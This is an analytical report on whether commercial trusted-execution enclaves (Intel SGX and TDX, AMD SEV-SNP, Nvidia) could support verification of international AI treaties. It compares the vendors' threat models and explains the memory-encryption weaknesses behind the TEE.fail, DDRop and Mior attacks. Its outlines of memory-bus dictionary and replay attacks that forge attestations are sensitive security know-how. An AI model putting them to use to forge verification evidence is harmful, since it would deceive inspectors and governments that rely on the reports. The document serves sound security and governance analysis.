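# Commercial trusted-execution threat models and the needs of adversarial treaty verification

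## What an enclave proves and what a treaty inspector needs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software, including its operating system. A program in an enclave can work on data that the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor can also sign a report, called an attestation, that lets a remote party learn what software the enclave started with. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed enclaves for server processors, and Nvidia has added a similar mode to its AI chips. Cloud companies rent this hardware to customers with sensitive data, a service called confidential computing.

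Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using enclaves to verify treaties. Governments that agreed to limit the training or deployment of powerful AI systems would each want evidence that the others were complying, and signed reports from AI data centres could be part of that evidence. But the inspected government, or a company answerable to it, would run the machines. It could physically open them, and it might have power over the chipmaker. Vendors designed enclaves for a less hostile setting, so it is unclear how much of the design would still work and whether engineers could harden the rest or would have to replace it.

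### From power-on to signed report

On an ordinary server, a small program fixed in the chip's read-only memory runs first. It loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system. On a cloud server, a program called the hypervisor also divides the machine into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the hypervisor normally manages the memory of every virtual machine and can therefore read it. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read the customer's data too. Encrypting the data on disk and over the network does not prevent this, because it must be decrypted before the processor can compute on it.

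Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, protects a single program, which developers have to split into a trusted and an untrusted part. Newer designs, mainly Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so existing software can run unchanged. This protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel will phase out SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

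To start a confidential virtual machine, the untrusted hypervisor copies the customer's software image into memory and passes it to the protected part of the system. In TDX, that part includes the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel that runs in its own isolated range of memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes how the processor reserves a set of memory-encryption key identifiers for the mode in which this module runs, where the hypervisor cannot access them.

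As the image loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, which is a short string that, for practical purposes, no other image will produce. Intel's specification for the TDX module provides one register for the build-time measurement and separate registers for run-time measurements. Before loading a component, software updates a run-time register by hashing its old value together with the component's hash. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load, and a later component cannot remove earlier ones from the record.

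Encryption protects the enclave's memory from then on. Data is in clear text inside the processor package, but the processor encrypts it in small blocks before sending it to the main memory chips and decrypts the blocks when they return. Each virtual machine has its own key, which no software can read. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by IBM researchers, adds that the processor can detect tampering with stored data when it loads it, but that TDX has no defence against someone who physically rolls memory back to an earlier state. An attacker could copy the encrypted contents of a memory region and restore them an hour later, putting back data that was once valid. TDX therefore lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest data written there. If an enclave kept a running total of its computation, such an attacker might be able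 to restore an earlier total.

To get an attestation, the remote party sends a new random number. The hardware puts this number into a report together with the measurement, the processor's model and firmware version, and an identifier for the individual chip. It then signs the report with a key that traces back, through certificates, to the chip vendor. The remote party checks the signature and certificates, confirms that the firmware has no known vulnerabilities and that the confidential mode is switched on, and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects. The report can also carry an encryption key for a private channel that ends inside the enclave. A careful customer waits until this channel is available to send the secrets that unlock its data, and sends them through it.

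AI work adds a step because most of the computation runs on separate accelerator chips with their own memory. Nvidia's H100 has its own confidential mode and attestation chain. A program that runs when the confidential virtual machine boots can fetch the accelerator's attestation report and attach it to the processor's. The two chips encrypt the traffic between them.

### What a valid report leaves open

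A recipient who has made all these checks knows that a processor with a certified key, in a specific state, started software with a specific hash. The recipient can know this only if the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that the claim depends on, works correctly.

The report leaves out much of what a recipient might want to know. The measurement covers only the start, and the host can add memory pages afterwards that no measurement reflects. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, explains this gap and the usual fix. The measured code must check the signature of any further code before starting it, and that code must do the same, up to the application itself. ANSSI found no cloud service for confidential virtual machines that let a customer audit this whole chain. The cloud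 company often supplies the firmware that runs first inside the enclave, and often does not publish it. Experts can already build a complete chain on bare-metal machines that the customer controls.

A hash also identifies software without showing that the software is any good. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program came from it, which requires a reproducible build, meaning that anybody can compile the same source into exactly the same file. An attestation report doesn't establish the enclave's location either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which attackers could divert a connection from a server that had passed attestation to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks the software's integrity but not the server's location.

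Two further limits matter little to a cloud customer. The design does not prevent the operator from switching off an enclave at any time. Each report also covers only one enclave, so it does not show what else the operator is running on the machine.

### ANSSI's four attackers

How much these gaps matter depends on who is trying to exploit them. ANSSI sorts attackers into four classes, which give a convenient scale for comparing designs:

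- Another tenant: a customer whose software shares the physical machine. Such an attacker starts with access only to its own resources and hopes to find a leak or a way out of its virtual machine.
- A malicious administrator: someone who runs the host system, such as a rogue employee. This attacker can alter software before it starts and can try to read or write its memory while it runs.
- A physical attacker: someone who can reach the server itself, which includes a cloud company acting in bad faith. This attacker can read and write the memory chips, tap or change the signals between components, and at the most skilled end extract secrets from the processor.
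- The manufacturer or its supply chain: anyone able to copy the private keys in the hardware. ANSSI puts in the same class attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers".

Ordinary virtual machines should already protect against other tenants, and ANSSI recommends confidential ones as an extra layer. Confidential computing is meant to stop a malicious administrator. Vendors do not undertake to protect against physical attackers or the manufacturer.

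ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough even against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. One reason is the incomplete boot chain. Another is that an operating system normally trusts the hardware beneath it, but in an enclave the attacker can fake part of that hardware. Researchers have changed the course of programs in confidential virtual machines by injecting interrupts that the software did not expect. They have also advanced enclaves one instruction at a time and inferred secrets from the pattern. ANSSI still values the technology as one layer of defence among several, but tells customers who face a hostile provider to move to one they trust or to run their own hardware under physical guard.

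That advice assumes the customer can use a different data centre, but an inspector who wants to know what a rival's data centre is doing has no such choice.

### Prover and verifier

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines an agreement's verifiability as the extent to which participating states can determine whether the others are complying, and argues that political feasibility can depend on it. Talks on AI came out of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that make those talks vulnerable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that an outsider can check, and cautions that the mechanisms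 for checking them vary in maturity. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation as a candidate mechanism alongside institutional audits, tamper-resistant software records and whistleblower protection, and holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to show that it complies, perhaps falsely, and the verifier tries to find out whether it does. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the prover may be a company or a government that regulates its own companies. The verifier may be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces, or an international body such as the International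 Atomic Energy Agency. The prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for, and the verifier checks the declarations.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), on monitoring data centres through their electricity use, lets the prover control the workload, the data, the number formats, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states. The verifier trusts its own meter and observes nothing else directly.

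Each side has legitimate reasons to keep secrets from the other. The prover's declarations would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), training code and users' data, which would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile intelligence service. The verifier may want to keep its test questions secret, since a prover who has seen them can prepare a model to pass. Enclaves look well suited to protecting both sides' secrets. Both parties read and agree on a program, then encrypt their material so that only that program, running on specific hardware, can decrypt it. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, leaves the enclave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, suggests running evaluations in enclaves with only mutually approved code, and requiring proof that the model tested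 is the one the prover trained or deployed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already run confidential safety evaluations this way in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

A pilot among willing partners does not show how the arrangement would work between rivals. If the enclave sits in the prover's building, the verifier's secret questions are inside a machine the prover can take apart.

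### How the roles shift

In the commercial case, the customer writes or chooses the software and uses the hardware to check whether the operator has tampered with it. Intel's white paper on TDX describes the party relying on an attestation as the owner of the workload or a user of its services. A treaty verifier is neither, because it wants to know about work that the operator, who is suspected of violating the treaty, does for itself with its own software.

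A cloud customer worries about theft, but a treaty verifier worries first about forgery, because the operator may produce valid-looking reports about computations that never took place or took place differently. Commercial designs commonly assume that the operator cannot do this. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestations, makes the typical assumption that the cloud provider may control the host operating system, the hypervisor and the network, but cannot manipulate attestation to misrepresent the state of the machine. That is a reasonable starting point for a cloud customer, because a provider has little to gain from attacking its own processors and could lose its business by doing so. A treaty verifier needs to establish that the operator cannot manipulate attestation, so it cannot simply assume this. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), on proving what commercial AI services compute, makes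 a related point when it calls a provider's signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". An attestation improves on a receipt because the signing key sits in hardware that the operator is not supposed to control, but only as long as the operator does not actually control that hardware.

A treaty inspector also lacks the leverage that a cloud customer has. The customer holds the keys to its own data and can withhold them if an enclave fails attestation, which leaves the operator nothing to steal. The prover in a treaty already has the model, the data and the chips. Unless some further arrangement prevents it, the prover needs no one's permission to run them, whether in an enclave that produces reports or outside one.

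### Accurate, within the rules, and complete

A verifier must therefore establish three things about the prover's declarations. For example, a company might declare a data centre of 10,000 AI chips and state that all of them are used only to answer users' requests with certain approved models.

The declarations must be accurate, meaning that the chips did the stated work with the stated models. They must also describe conduct that follows the rules, since a prover might truthfully report that it deployed a model without a required safety test and hope that nobody notices. Finally, they must be complete, with no significant computation left out. Baker and colleagues divide completeness in two, because a prover might hide work on declared chips or have whole clusters that it never declared. They are concerned with large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months.

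Enclaves help with some of these tasks more than others. If the hardware is sound, an enclave that runs an approved program and logs each job gives good evidence of accuracy. The same program can enforce some of the rules, for example by refusing any model that is not on an agreed list. Completeness is much harder to show because, as Gloria Z points out, an operator can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the monitored one, with a different model and no logging. The two are isolated from each other by design, so the monitored machine's attestations remain true but cannot reveal the second machine.

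Small omissions add up at this scale. Suppose the company diverts 1% of its 10,000 chips, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Together, the hundred diverted chips perform 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. Gloria Z chose 10^24 because it is the strict threshold for training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. This rough estimate assumes the chips run at full speed throughout, but it gives an idea of how precise the accounting would have to be.

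Baker and colleagues sketch a way to get completeness from the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only approved system software. If the prover could never switch it off, that software could record every job on the chip, and the prover could not suppress the entries. Undeclared clusters would still need some other check. The approach also relies more on the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current AI chips to be open to attack.

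Excellent evidence about declared work is of little use if undeclared work is easy to hide, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the place where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the overall chance of detection as roughly that of the weakest check, though they note an exception when the prover spreads small violations over several places.

### A cheat who must stay hidden

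Probably no hardware could withstand unlimited attempts by a powerful state to break it, but treaties can work with a lower standard. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do. A tamper-evident device shows that somebody has opened it, and is far easier to build than a tamper-proof one, which becomes useless when opened.

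The argument rests on a particular picture of the prover, which cryptographers call a covert adversary after work by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it expects to remain undetected. A state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while secretly breaking it fits the description. A state that is ready to walk out does not, though its departure would at least be visible. Let P be the chance of detection, C the cost to the prover of being caught and G its gain from cheating. Deterrence works when

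P × C > G.

Random checks can make P large at moderate expense. Suppose that a share p of the prover's declared jobs breaks the rules, and that the verifier picks n jobs at random. Let s be the chance that a check on an offending job exposes the offence. A single check then succeeds with probability ps. If the checks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

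P = 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

If 1% of jobs contain violations and the test never misses one (s = 1), the chance that 300 checks all come back clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the prover about 95% of the time. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is large, so 300 checks work as well for a hundred million jobs as for a hundred thousand. At these odds, the prover is deterred if it would lose slightly more by being caught than it hoped to gain.

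The result is sensitive to s. If a check exposes only one offence in ten (s = 0.1), 300 checks give a detection chance of about 26%, and the penalty for being caught must be nearly four times the gain. The verifier can restore the chance to 95% by making about 3,000 checks. If s = 0, the formula gives P = 1 − 1^n = 0 for every n, so neither more checks nor a larger penalty helps.

For enclaves, s could be 0. A prover who has extracted a signing key can attach a valid signature to any report, and a verifier who checks only signatures will accept them all. The formula assumes that checks fail independently, but this attack defeats every check at once. If the verifier puts the chance that the prover has such an attack at one in five, and the test is otherwise perfect, the overall chance of detection with 300 checks is 0.8 × 95%, or about 76%. Even with unlimited checks, it never rises above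 80%. Only a different kind of check, one that does not depend on the same key, can raise that limit. Undeclared jobs pose a similar problem because they can never be drawn in the sample.

The consequences of being caught are also uncertain. A report may fail to verify because of fraud, a software bug or a faulty chip, so a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction risks less by cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and escalating to focused investigations and then a temporary pause of the cluster.

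| | Cloud customer | Treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Another tenant, or an administrator who wants the customer's data | The state and companies that run the machines, choose the software and want false reports accepted |
| Physical access | Possible for some staff, within the limits of locks, cameras and the provider's own rules | Full access except where inspectors or seals prevent it, with identical machines on which to rehearse |
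| Time | The length of the job; the customer can move its work elsewhere | Years, including the period before monitoring begins |
| Trust in the vendor | Accepted as a condition of using the product | Doubtful for at least one side if the vendor is subject to the other side's government |
| Cost of failure | Exposure of the customer's data, with legal and commercial damage | A rival gains a secret advantage while the verifier's own side keeps to the limits |

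## What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA leave out of scope

Chip vendors publish threat models, which list the attackers their enclaves are meant to withstand. A vendor does not promise to stop attacks it declares out of scope, and usually will not issue fixes for them. A prover who plans to cheat can read these documents too, and has good reason to try the excluded attacks first.

The industry's common reference is the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The Consortium, an industry body, aims to make attacks on running enclaves no longer "economically or logically viable" for whoever owns or operates the machine. It concedes that this goal depends on the type of attacker, and that nation states may weigh the costs differently. A million-dollar price would probably deter someone after hospital records, but it might not deter a government that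 hoped to gain a lasting military advantage from a hidden training run.

### Attacks through software

The vendors agree most closely about the host's software. In its white paper *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD (2020) asks customers to trust the AMD chip, its small built-in security processor, and the confidential virtual machine. AMD treats everything else as malicious and possibly working together, including the startup firmware, the hypervisor, attached devices and other tenants' virtual machines. Earlier versions of the technology assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that might have bugs but would not attack the virtual machines it runs.

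SEV-SNP is designed to ensure that when a virtual machine reads its private memory, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, AMD added a table with one entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines can use. Each entry records the page's owner, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else. A hostile hypervisor therefore can't overwrite a page with an older copy of that page. AMD lists this as "replay protection", but the processor can only block writes that pass through it. Someone who alters the memory chips directly bypasses this check, so AMD's replay protection doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that a read always returns the last value written.

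Intel makes a similar promise in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026), which rates the company's server processors as protecting secrecy, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* covers administrators who try to read a virtual machine's memory, copy unencrypted model weights from disk or attach debugging tools.

Nvidia also divides a deployment among several parties, trusting the model provider to define the approved workload, the platform operator to launch it correctly, and a separate authority to release the keys. Nvidia does not claim to protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, or against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. These limits are reasonable when the parties are separate businesses that watch one another, but in a treaty the prover could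 be the model provider, platform operator and application developer at once.

### Physical access, side channels and supply chains

The documents differ on which physical attacks are in scope. The Consortium includes "basic" ones, such as reading memory chips after removing them from a machine (a cold-boot attack), monitoring the bus that connects processor and memory, and plugging a malicious device into a port. It excludes long or invasive attacks on the processor, such as scraping away the chip's layers or probing it with an electron microscope. It also warns that vendors differ on integrity, rollback and replay. AMD covers cold-boot attacks but excludes attacks on the memory bus while the virtual machine is running, and Nvidia excludes all physical attacks.

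AMD's exclusion was less clear in 2020 than it later became. Its threat table listed offline analysis of memory chips and active corruption of memory, but not passive monitoring of the live memory bus. When researchers used passive monitoring in the TEE.fail attack, AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope, citing that table, and that it planned no mitigation. The Consortium's text puts bus monitoring in scope, so a customer who relied on the industry's definition would have expected protection that AMD does not offer.

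Another gap is side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access rather than through the data itself. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that reads a secret key bit by bit. For each 0 it doubles a number, and for each 1 it doubles the number and then does an addition. If the two cases use different amounts of power, someone with a power meter can work out the key. A programmer can fix this by inserting a dummy addition after each 0. Because software developers can prevent leaks like this one, the Consortium divides responsibility between them and the vendors.

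AMD likewise leaves software developers to defend against most side channels. It does not prevent fingerprinting, in which the host uses access patterns to identify the program an enclave is running. AMD reasons that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than its choice of program. A treaty verifier might disagree, since a prover who could recognise the verifier's safety tests from outside the enclave would know when to behave well.

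The operator can switch off an enclave by design. AMD promises that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine or terminate a guest. A cloud company needs this power to manage its servers. *Confidential Computing*, a 2025 survey by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, found that Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM all treat denial of service against the guest as out of scope.

Supply-chain attacks are mostly out of scope. The Consortium says enclaves should withstand crude changes such as an added debugging port, but it excludes attacks on the processor during manufacture and attacks on the keys when the manufacturer creates or installs them. The vendors' designs also assume that their own hardware can be trusted, which is a problem for a state that suspects the vendor's government.

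| Threat | Consortium | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | In scope | In scope, with the hypervisor presumed malicious | In scope | In scope |
| Other tenants | In scope | In scope | In scope | Outside the trust boundary |
| Removed memory chips | In scope | In scope | Secrecy only | Out of scope |
| Live memory bus | Monitoring in scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
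| Side channels | Shared between vendors and developers | Mostly left to developers | Mostly left to developers | Out of scope |
| Denial of service against the guest | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Supply chain | Crude changes in scope; chip manufacture and key installation out | AMD's hardware fully trusted | Intel's hardware and firmware trusted | Supplier of the confidential-computing software trusted to implement it correctly |

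### Where marketing goes further

The vendors' documents explicitly exclude physical attacks. ANSSI observes, however, that commercial providers present confidential computing as making a remote machine as safe as a local one, which would include resistance to such attacks.

The Consortium adds to the confusion by defining an enclave as providing some assurance against unauthorised parties, including "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". It does not say until the threat model that this excludes anyone with enough time and the right tools.

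The *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* (Intel, 2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads through confidential computing and TDX Connect, which extends TDX to attached devices such as accelerators. The phrase may refer only to the path between the chips, but a buyer could easily think it also covers someone tapping the server's memory. Intel's technical paper from the same year does not claim to stop that attack. Cisco, which sells servers, describes a trustworthy system as "provably secure" and calls confidential computing a core feature of such a system, but none of the threat models above contains a proof of security.

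ANSSI also advises customers to treat what cloud companies call "confidential services" with the same caution as the ordinary versions. One example is a database that the provider says it runs inside enclaves. The provider still controls the service and shares it among customers, who can never meaningfully attest it.

### ANSSI's assessment

Independent certification could settle some of these doubts. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a laboratory tests a product against a published set of requirements called a protection profile. When ANSSI published its assessment in October 2025, it had certified several enclaves under the scheme, but none could run a remote party's software and prove to that party what was running. No protection profile covered this ability, which ANSSI calls secure remote execution, and no confidential-computing platform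 from Intel, AMD or Arm had been evaluated under Common Criteria. Customers had to rely on the vendors' documentation and on outside researchers looking for flaws.

ANSSI notes that attackers have regularly circumvented trusted-execution protections since the technology emerged about ten years earlier. It finds the technology too weak against a hostile administrator, even though the vendors include that attacker in their stated scope. The vendors exclude physical attackers and state-level attackers in the supply chain. ANSSI warns that a physical attacker may extract keys or replay old data in ways that "void all guarantees provided by remote attestation".

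ANSSI also concluded that the technology is not enough on its own to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French government's standard for trusted cloud services. That section covers protection from non-European law. The treaty verifier faces a similar problem, because in both cases a foreign government might compel a company to act against the people relying on it.

A new protection profile would give rival governments an agreed set of tests, which they currently lack. But if the profile used the vendors' current scope, a certified product could still fail against the treaty's main adversary.

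### The tree in early SGX

Intel once sold enclaves with stronger protection against physical attack, and publicly explained why it dropped it. The original SGX, for PC processors, could detect data that had been altered or replaced with an older version.

A processor moves data to and from memory in 64-byte lines. In client SGX, each protected line had its own counter, which went up whenever the processor wrote to the line. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for restoring such protection on servers, explains that the counter was an input to the encryption, so writing the same data twice to the same place produced different ciphertexts. The processor also stored a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can compute without a secret key, so an attacker who changed the encrypted line could not produce a matching one.

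Counters and tags do not guarantee freshness by themselves. They are stored in ordinary memory along with the data, so an attacker can restore an old line together with its old counter and tag, and all three will match. To detect this, the processor would need its own reliable record of the current counters, but a chip doesn't have room for millions of them.

Intel's solution was to arrange the counters in a tree. The processor put them in groups of eight and computed a tag for each group from its eight counters and one counter in a parent group. The parent counter went up whenever the group changed. Parent groups had their own parent groups, and so on until the counters at the top were few enough to keep inside the chip. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) describes this structure with 56-bit counters.

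Suppose an attacker restores an old version of a memory line. The line no longer matches its counter, so the attacker must also restore the old counter group. That group's tag then doesn't match its parent counter, so the attacker must restore the parent group too, and so on up to the top. The top counter is inside the processor, where the attacker cannot change it.

### What the tree cost

Eight 56-bit counters and their tag fit into one 64-byte line, so the bottom level of the tree takes up an eighth as much memory as the data. The next level takes an eighth of that. Adding all the levels gives

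1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7,

or about 14%. If the tags on the data lines take up roughly another eighth, the total overhead is about 27%. That is some 137 megabytes for 512 megabytes of protected data, and about 270 gigabytes for a terabyte.

The tree also uses bandwidth. To verify a line from memory, the processor has to check the counters above it, level by level, until it reaches one already stored on the chip. Each additional level multiplies the memory covered by eight. A terabyte is 2,048 times as much memory as 512 megabytes, so it needs four more levels, and a read may need up to four more fetches. The designers could instead keep the same number of levels, but the chip would have to store 2,048 times as many top-level counters.

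*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first released in 2021, explains why Intel removed the tree from the server version of SGX. Intel had expected applications to keep only small amounts of data in enclaves, but developers had started to put whole applications in them, and cloud companies wanted enclaves that could span several processors in one server. Studies had found that programs using a lot of SGX memory slowed down because of the extra fetches the tree required. Removing it left only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

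*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) gives the resulting increase in protected memory as from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that use enclaves, gives it as from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes. The figures probably differ because of which chip generation each source counts and whether it counts one processor or two.

The tree had also stopped some software attacks, so Intel needed substitutes. For example, hostile software could configure a server so that a protected and an unprotected address led to the same place in memory, then use the unprotected one to reach protected data. The server version marks each SGX line with a bit in the spare storage that server memory keeps for error correction. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor detects the mismatch and disables SGX. Firmware also checks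 at startup that no two addresses within the protected region lead to the same place.

Johnson and colleagues judge that, with these additions, the server version protects against software attacks as well as the client version does. They state that it has lost integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. It keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, for example by stealing a memory module, rather than watching it change.

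### How AES-XTS differs

The new limit on secrecy comes from the encryption method. Let P be a 16-byte block of data, A its address, n its counter, K a secret key and C the resulting ciphertext. Let E be the AES encryption function, and ⊕ the operation that combines two strings bit by bit. In simplified form, client SGX computed

C = P ⊕ E_K(A, n).

The counter n changes with every write, so C changes even when P does not. Server SGX and TDX use a mode called AES-XTS, which computes

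C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where T depends on the address and a second key. Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next. While the keys stay the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which is why cryptographers call the scheme deterministic.

Suppose a block contains only a flag showing whether a training job has approval. The block has two possible ciphertexts. An attacker who watches the memory bus while submitting one approved job and one unapproved job learns which ciphertext corresponds to each, and can read the flag from then on without the key. For data with more possible values, the attacker builds a larger dictionary matching ciphertexts to values. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an Intel attestation key.

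Programmers can make the dictionary harder to build by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel cautions that doing this just once merely makes the dictionary larger. The random value has to change with every write, and storing it takes up memory.

AMD's encryption is also deterministic, and at first this exposed it to software attacks as well. The hypervisor could read the encrypted contents of a guest's memory, and Bertani and colleagues recount how researchers recovered secrets by watching the ciphertext change. AMD patched the part of memory that stores the processor's registers, but other regions remained vulnerable. A software defence called Cipherfix randomises sensitive writes, but it can make a program take up to 40 times as long to run. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from an attacker on the memory bus.

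AES-XTS also does not detect tampering. If somebody alters the ciphertext, the processor decrypts it into a meaningless value and continues. If somebody restores an old ciphertext at its original address, it decrypts normally, which is why TDX lacks freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap, which it also finds in server SGX and SEV-SNP. The paper compares such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

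### TDX's two integrity modes

Intel offers two integrity modes for TDX. In logical integrity mode, each memory line carries one bit that records whether protected software wrote it. If a confidential virtual machine reads a line that the host has overwritten, the processor detects the wrong bit and returns a fixed pattern with an error. If the host reads a protected line, it also gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, which prevents the kind of software attack that AMD had to patch.

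The bit works as long as every access goes through the processor. It contains no secret, so someone who controls the memory hardware could copy or set it along with the data. Bertani and colleagues describe a subtler weakness that Google's security researchers found. A hostile host that could switch off error correction might flip the bit by causing electrical disturbances in the memory. Intel responded by locking the relevant settings before TDX starts.

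Cryptographic integrity mode adds a MAC of 28 or 29 bits to each line of memory (Intel gives both figures). The processor computes the MAC with a secret key from the ciphertext, the ownership bit and a value that depends on the line's address, so it can detect a line that someone has altered or moved to a different address. With 28 bits, a random guess at the MAC succeeds about once in 270 million attempts.

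A replay attack requires no guessing because the MAC contains no counter. An old ciphertext and its MAC still match if an attacker puts both back at the same address under the same key. Intel therefore rates protection against physical replay as "No" in both logical and cryptographic modes. It rates physical integrity as "No" in logical mode and "Partial" in cryptographic mode.

Cryptographic mode has much less overhead than the tree because the MAC fits into storage that server memory already has for error correction, so it needs no extra memory or bandwidth. But this leaves less room for error-correcting codes and makes the server somewhat less reliable. Intel (2025), in a statement published after the first of the recent bus attacks, says the mode is available on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. A verifier could require the mode to get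 some protection against data being altered, but it would not detect data being replaced with an older copy.

### The vendors' case

In 2020, AMD justified excluding live bus attacks by citing their complexity and the local access and resources they require. This is a fair argument for a well-run cloud data centre. An employee would have to get past the guards and cameras, open a particular customer's server and fit a device between its processor and memory unnoticed. The cloud company has a strong commercial interest in preventing that. Encryption without an integrity tree still protects against the theft of a memory module, which is easier, and most customers would probably prefer the extra speed and memory to protection from an attack they are unlikely to face.

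Intel adds that anyone relying on an enclave should know how well the machine's owner protects the building that houses it. In its 2025 statement, Intel explains that a platform owner can identify its machines' certificates so that a customer can check that an attestation came from one of those machines. Intel did not plan to list the bus attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it had already stated the limits of its encryption in 2021.

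AMD's argument about resources has weakened, because Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Physical access is now the main obstacle, so how reasonable the exclusions are depends on how far the guard can be trusted. They suit a customer who trusts the cloud company but not all of its employees, but not a customer who fears the company itself. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks using enclaves in the latter situation, accepting machines from strangers on the basis of a valid attestation.

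A treaty verifier is in a similar position to those networks. Intel's certificates might show that a report came from a known data centre, but the prover employs the guards there and could let someone tamper with the hardware.

### Changes announced in 2026

Vendors can't fix existing chips with an update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory-encryption engine of current processors through microcode, the low-level software that Intel can replace after sale, so stronger protection would need new hardware.

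Intel does not appear to have announced any protection that restores freshness. Its table from April 2026 still lists no physical replay protection in either mode. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that Intel plans to retire SGX in favour of TDX. The plan includes trusted connections to other devices and quantum-resistant cryptography, but neither would let a processor check whether the data in its memory is current. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

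AMD's plans for its server processors are less clear. In November, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company was building "backside protection" into its silicon. The chip pictured in the article is from AMD's Versal Gen 2 family, which is separate from the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP. Protecting the back of a chip could make its circuits harder to probe, but an attacker on the memory bus works outside the chip.

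## TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior, three attacks by whoever runs the server

Between October 2025 and November 2026, academic researchers published three attacks that let a server's operator produce false attestation reports. TEE.fail and DDRop both use an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from their threat models. Mior uses software that AMD treats as hostile, without tampering with the memory bus, so it tests a protection that AMD claims to offer.

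| | TEE.fail | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Access | Control of the host's software, and equipment attached to its memory | Control of the host's software, and one brief visit to fit a circuit board | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, and an add-in card |
| Missing guarantee | Encryption that hides repeated values | Freshness | Correct setup of the table that protects memory |
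| Cost | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts | No purpose-built hardware |
| Chips | Intel fifth-generation Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Intel with TDX or server SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) |
| False reports | Any contents, signed with an extracted Intel key | A false measurement in a report from a genuine TDX machine | A false measurement in a report from a genuine SEV-SNP machine |
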